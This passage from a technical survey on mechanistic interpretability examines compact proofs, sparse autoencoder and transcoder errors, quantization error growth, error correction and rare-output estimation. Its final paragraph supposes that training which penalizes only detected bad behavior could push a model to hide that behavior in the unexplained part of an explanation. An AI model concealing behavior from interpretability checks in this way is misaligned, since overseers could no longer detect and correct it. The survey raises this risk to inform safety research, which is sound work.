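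### Proofs for networks with a nonlinear layer

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later extended compact proofs to networks with ReLUs in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Attention is fixed in these models, and the only nonlinear part is a layer of 512 ReLUs.

The team found that this layer approximates an integral. Most neurons respond to a wave of one frequency $k$, shifted by their own angle $\phi$, and they affect the output through a wave shifted by about $2\phi$. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their sum for inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$ would be

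$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest at the correct answer. The real neurons act like a finite set of rectangles under this curve.

The proof uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the error of the rectangles. The part of the curve that needs a bound changes by at most 2 per unit of angle, so the bound on a rectangle's error depends on how far the rectangle extends from its neuron's angle. One pass through the neurons bounds the error for all 3,481 inputs. For the four frequencies in the main model, the proved bound was 48–70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error was 3–5%.

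Yip and colleagues attribute part of this gap to cancellation. When a region with too many rectangles is next to one with too few, the two errors partly offset each other, but the team knows no efficient way to compute by how much. The bound also covers only the approximation inside the ReLU layer, so it isn't a bound on the whole model's accuracy.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved whole-model accuracies for networks with one hidden layer. One task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

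Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. By symmetry, this network scores the correct answer highest by the same margin on every input. The program then computes an upper bound on the unexplained term, which is the difference between the real network's output scores and the idealized ones. If that bound is small enough compared with the margin, the real network must be right too. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either of two earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

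### Attempts to cover several layers

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs for a four-layer language model that writes short stories. It uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of active features reconstructs the activations at many layers. The proof tracks the error from layer to layer using the recursion derived earlier.

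Each layer adds new error, partly because a ReLU's response to several features together is not the sum of its responses to each one. The proof keeps only the largest feature at each neuron and bounds the rest. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for about 30% of the total size of the features' inputs to a neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

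The resulting bounds are informative within a single feedforward layer but vacuous for the whole model, and the treatment of attention and normalization is unfinished. The crosscoder's reconstruction error is another obstacle, since in the last layer it is so large that even a perfect bound on it would guarantee little. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction preserved over 90% of the first feedforward layer's contribution to the model's performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

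Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verifiers instead. For each layer of GPT-2, they prove an upper bound on the error of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder over a set of activations representing rewordings of a sentence. The bound grows in later layers. The largest error they find by direct search also grows, so the growth isn't just due to a loose bound. Retraining one autoencoder to be easier to verify cut its bound by about 90%.

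These guarantees don't yet connect from one layer to the next. When the verifier carries a set of inputs through the whole model, the set becomes too large to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff build a new set at each layer from sampled activations. To link the layers, they propose giving each one a box of allowed inputs and proving that every output of one layer lies inside the next layer's box. So far the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at the sixth layer.

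*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verifiers to circuits, the subsets of a network that researchers believe are responsible for a behavior. Its guarantees can cover a continuous range of values for the rest of the network, which is close to pessimal ablation within fixed limits. The method relies on existing verifiers, so it has the same difficulties with large networks. None of these works gives a useful guarantee about the output of a language model with several layers.

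### Is there a short reason why errors don't compound?

Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there may be no short, understandable reason why approximation errors do not compound across layers. They cite work on error correction in networks with random weights. If they are right, better explanations alone would not make compact proofs work for deep models.

The entries of the four remainders in $R$ look roughly normally distributed, so the team replaced them with random numbers of the same sizes. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. This partial test therefore shows no special cancellation that keeps $R$ small in the trained model, whose errors line up slightly more than they would by chance. The errors are largest for large numbers. The team suspects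 that noise matters less there because the runner-up is usually further behind.

There is a short, approximate explanation for why the error $R$ stays small in this case. The four remainders are nearly unrelated to one another, and for unrelated matrices of this width, each multiplication divides the product of the Frobenius norms by about $\sqrt{32}$. Three multiplications reduce that product from 1,932 to about 11, and the actual Frobenius norm of $R$ is about 12.

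The reason isn't a proof, because other matrices with the same norms could line up and produce a far larger error. Multiplying the matrices would rule this out. That takes about 260,000 multiplications for 6,144 weights, which is trivial at this size, but it doesn't explain why the errors fail to line up. With ReLUs or attention between the matrices, there would be no single product to compute, and finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general.

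The conjecture looks wrong for this term if it is about reasons, but remains open if it is about proofs. The failure to find a short proof is only weak evidence that none exists, since a few lines of algebra lowered the least computationally demanding limit on $R$ from 2,732 to 97. But Yip and colleagues had a detailed explanation of their ReLU layer and still could not prove how much its errors cancel.

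The answer affects what we can infer about an explanation from a loose bound. Gross and colleagues treat difficulty in proving things about a network as difficulty in understanding it, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations. (Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.) A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, since a program can't prove high accuracy from a badly wrong account of the model. But the seed-123 explanation described the attention scores to within about a quarter of a step, and the recursive limit on what it left out was still more than 50 times too large. A loose bound may therefore reflect a poor explanation, or a good one whose small errors nobody knows how to combine.

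## How approximation errors behave inside real models

The bounds in the transformer proof grew because they allowed errors to line up at every multiplication. When researchers insert an approximation into a trained language model, the output usually changes far less than a product bound allows, but errors build up over layers and become very large on a few inputs.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

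The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the activation often predicts this error, which it would not do if the error were pure noise. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, a linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. Another linear function usually explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

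A researcher could therefore add a linear correction to the explanation. If it removed half of the error's variance, the norm of the remaining error would fall by about 29%. The correction would be a large matrix that nobody has interpreted, so it would do more to tighten a bound than to explain the model. The other half of the error is harder to remove. In the middle layers, its size hardly changed when larger autoencoders used the same number of directions per activation. Restoring either half recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of that half.

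In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether these errors do more damage than random ones. Replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions changed its predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding random errors of the same length. *Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) repeated the test and found a factor of 3. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the output scores, so a factor of 4.5 in KL divergence corresponds to a change in the scores only about 2.1 times as large.

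Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that reconstruction errors do more damage than Gurnee's random errors of the same length, but questioned the comparison because Gurnee's errors spread evenly over all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they used random errors that varied in the same way as real activations, most of the gap disappeared, although how closely the two matched differed between layers. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as ordinary variation of the same length.

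The length of an error is a poor guide to its effect. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can be equally accurate and equally sparse but preserve different information. For example, one might get the first coordinate wrong and the other the second. If later layers use only the first coordinate, an error in the second is harmless. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's feedforward blocks and trained a linear correction for the output. This reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it changed the model's predictions less.

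### Replacing several layers at once

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced one feedforward block of the small language model Pythia 160M with a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the block. This raised the loss to that of a version of the model trained on only 25% of the data. The researchers expected that replacing every block would make the model unusable.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every block in their four-layer model with transcoders. Those trained separately for each layer raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 when inserted one at a time and by 0.56–0.99 when inserted together. Adding the separate effects would give 0.52–0.76, so the errors compounded only a little over four layers.

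The team also trained transcoders together, in two ways. In one, each transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the other, it received activations from the original model. The team then tested both kinds on both inputs:

| Inputs during training | Loss increase on inputs with earlier errors | Loss increase on original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| With earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
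| Original | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |

These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. In the bottom row, transcoders that did very well on original inputs failed once those inputs contained errors. A researcher who measures fresh errors on the real network's activations must therefore also limit how sensitive the explained layers are to input errors. The team's weight decomposition was much more stable, with a loss increase of 0.32–0.42 in every test, including the one done one layer at a time.

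Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* replaced every feedforward block in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the feedforward outputs of later layers. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If every layer preserved the same share of predictions, that share would be about 96%.

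For a given prompt, the method can restore an exact match by adding the errors back. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) found that, with the best of four transcoder designs, about 38% of the input's influence on the output then passed through at least one error term.

In image models, the effect of approximation errors depends on which layers are replaced and on what counts as the same output. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced its late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator still produced qualitatively the same pictures after all 32 of its feedforward blocks were replaced. This is a looser test than checking whether a language model's top prediction stays the same, because pictures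 can look alike despite many small differences.

### Rounding errors over many layers

Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. This adds an error at every layer, as does an explanation that leaves out a little of each weight matrix.

When Chen and colleagues rounded the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B to four bits per weight, each matrix changed by roughly 9% of its size. The error in the final activation averaged about 15% of the activation's length in one measurement and about 25% across three datasets. Xu's worst-case bound allows later blocks to multiply an error from the first block by more than 100 billion, even if every block's Lipschitz constant were only 0.5.

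The effect on the output was also modest. The loss rose by 0.02–0.04, and accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points. But the model's top prediction changed at 8–13% of positions, so good average performance doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will stay the same.

Training accounts for much of this robustness. In a copy of the model with random weights, rounding changed the matrices by almost the same relative amount as in the trained model, but the final error was 5.5 times as large. Even then, the error grew roughly as depth to the power 0.8, far slower than exponentially.

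Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured growth at each layer in smaller Qwen3 models. If $R_l$ is the squared error entering layer $l$, divided by the squared size of the activations, then

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l ,$$

where $Q_l$ is the new error and $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer changes the old one. This resembles the worst-case recursion, with a factor measured on text in place of the Lipschitz constant. Repeating the formula from the first layer closely reproduced the measured errors.

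The smaller models amplified errors throughout their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserved or slightly reduced them. The table gives the share of each model's above-chance benchmark performance that remained after rounding.

| Bits per weight | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

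The larger models also introduced smaller errors, so weaker amplification explains only part of their advantage. At two bits, all of them failed.

Some architectures make errors worse. Looped transformers, for example, pass activations through the same layers several times. *LoopQuant* (2026) tested two of them with weights and activations rounded to four bits. Under conventional quantization methods, the error jumped at the start of new passes and at one point exceeded 120% of the activation's norm.

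### Why trained models can reduce errors

In Qwen3-32B, new errors partly cancel old ones. Chen and colleagues traced almost all of this cancellation to the way each block responds to the error it receives. The change in the block's own weights contributed less than 0.1% of it. The same response could therefore oppose an unexplained term. However, the team tested only rounding errors, and an unexplained term might point in directions that the model doesn't correct.

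Growing activations also reduce relative error. If an activation's length rises from 10 to 40 while its error stays at 2, the relative error falls from 20% to 5%. Normalization then rescales the activation and the error together, so later computations receive the smaller relative error. In Qwen3-32B, this growth offset 18% of the squared relative error that the layers added, and cancellation offset 63%.

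The output layer further protects the most likely tokens. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and a fixed vector for that token. The rounding errors mostly rotated the activation, by 12.5 degrees on average. According to the team's formula, a rotation of that size in a random direction typically changes a score by about 0.7% when the angle between the activation and the token's vector is 70 degrees, and by about 14% when it is 89 degrees. The highest-scoring tokens tend to have the smaller angles. But the formula may not apply to an unexplained term, which need not rotate the activation in a random direction.

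Small errors may also fall within a plateau, a region around an activation where the output barely changes. Lee and Heimersheim saw plateaus in GPT-2, most clearly for the errors of autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions. The predictions changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, while two real activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average. Some of this flatness comes from measuring the change with KL divergence, which grows with the square of small changes. Still, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial activations built from autoencoder directions. A network that runs on reconstructed activations could therefore be less protected against small errors than the original.

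### Error correction with overlapping features

Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up some interference from the others. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how a deep network could compute with such features without the interference building up.

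Their answer includes layers that correct errors. They assume that each feature is either off or on, represented by 0 or 1, and that only a few are on at once. A simplified correction for one feature is

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac34\right).$$

The function $g$ maps every value up to ¼ to 0 and every value from ¾ upwards to 1. If each layer adds an error of at most ¼ to a value of 0 or 1 and then applies $g$, $g$ removes the error at every layer, however deep the network is.

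The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is 2, because $g$ doubles the distance between values from ¼ to ¾. Applying $g$ 20 times gives a product bound of about a million. This bound is exact, since a tiny change at $x = ½$ doubles at every step. The network can therefore be extremely sensitive at one input and completely insensitive at the inputs it normally uses. A bound restricted to values within ¼ of 0 or 1 would show that the errors vanish.

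When features are in superposition, a correction layer has to reduce the errors in many features using fewer neurons than features. Hänni and colleagues construct networks of width $d$ that can imitate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, at any depth polynomial in $d$. They chose the weights to make this work, so the result shows that error correction is possible but doesn't show that language models learn it.

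### Estimates that assume independence

If nothing is known about how errors interact, a natural guess is that their directions are random and independent. Their inner products then average to zero, so their squared lengths add on average, and $N$ errors of length $d$ have a typical combined length of $d\sqrt N$. For 64 errors of length 1, the typical combined length is 8, compared with 64 in the worst case.

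Even a weak tendency to line up matters. If every pair of errors has cosine similarity $\rho$, the combined length is

$$d\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}\,.$$

With 64 errors and $\rho = 0.1$, the total is about 22 instead of 8.

Estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low for real models. Over the first 48 layers of Qwen3-32B, cancellation removed about half of the squared error, so an estimate of the total error that added the squares of the measured errors would be about 42% too high. In the small transformer from the previous section, an estimate using independent random matrices was about 29% too low. Both estimates are much closer to the true error than any available worst-case bound.

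Independent errors don't always grow as the square root of depth. In the random copy of Qwen3-32B, old and new errors were almost perpendicular, but the total error grew faster than that. Each block also responded to the errors in its input, so later blocks added larger errors. An estimate has to include that response, as the measured factors $G_l$ do.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, looked for general rules behind such estimates. Their starting point is the default

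$$\mathbb E[XY] = \mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y],$$

which says that, without a reason to expect two quantities to be correlated, one should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. The estimate can change when someone finds such a reason. For residual blocks, the default sets the average inner product of old and new errors to zero. Evidence that trained blocks push back against old errors would then lower the estimate.

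The three researchers use the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. They proposed consistency conditions for a good estimator and found that no existing candidate met them all. They left open whether any estimator could accept the valid arguments without also accepting misleading ones. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can turn out to be wrong when a new argument arrives.

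### Structured, rare and adversarial errors

Treating an unexplained term as noise is risky because it may contain part of the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits interpreted in *Sparse Feature Circuits* recovered only 21% of the model's performance on their tasks, relative to a baseline with average activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and updates, severely disrupted the model.

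The essay *what is the functional role of sae errors* found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B when the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Discussing these preliminary results, one of the researchers adds that swapping in the error terms from a sentence that needed the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. So the errors seemed to carry information about the sentence.

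Someone who favors typical-case estimates can reply that the estimates should be improved to account for structure in the errors, though this is possible only for structure that somebody has found. Engels and colleagues found that a large part of the error is predictable, and Zhou and colleagues used measurements at each layer to predict how errors build up.

Rare errors are harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues excluded about 0.28% of positions from their averages because the activations there had changed drastically in length. At these positions, cancellation no longer kept the rounded model close to the original, although the output didn't always fail.

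Rare large errors can make a model's output change far more often while barely affecting the average error size. Suppose a choice between two tokens changes whenever an error exceeds 0.5, and the error normally follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The choice then changes on about 3 in 10 million inputs. If the error is instead 1 on one input in 10,000, the standard deviation rises only to about 0.1005, but the choice changes about 350 times as often.

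Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of an error above 0.5 to the average squared error divided by 0.25, or about 4% here. This holds for any distribution of errors, not just a bell curve, as long as the average is correct for the inputs the model will receive. But a limit of 4% is far too high for a behavior that would be dangerous even once in a million uses.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate such small probabilities in small transformers. One approach searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the search's bias toward those inputs. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. Neither gives a guarantee. The search, for example, can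 miss inputs that produce the rare output.

An adversary can make rare errors common by choosing inputs that cause them. The adversary attacking the weight decomposition in the first section had more freedom, because they could choose which parts of the weights to remove. Someone using a finished model can choose only the input, and the unexplained term is a fixed function of that input. A bound that covers every error of a given size may therefore be much too pessimistic.

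Assuming that the errors are independent is unsafe even if an adversary can only choose inputs, because the attacker will keep the inputs on which the errors add up instead of canceling. Training could have a similar effect without an attacker. If developers penalize bad behavior only when an explanation reveals it, training could favor versions of that behavior that fall in the unexplained part.
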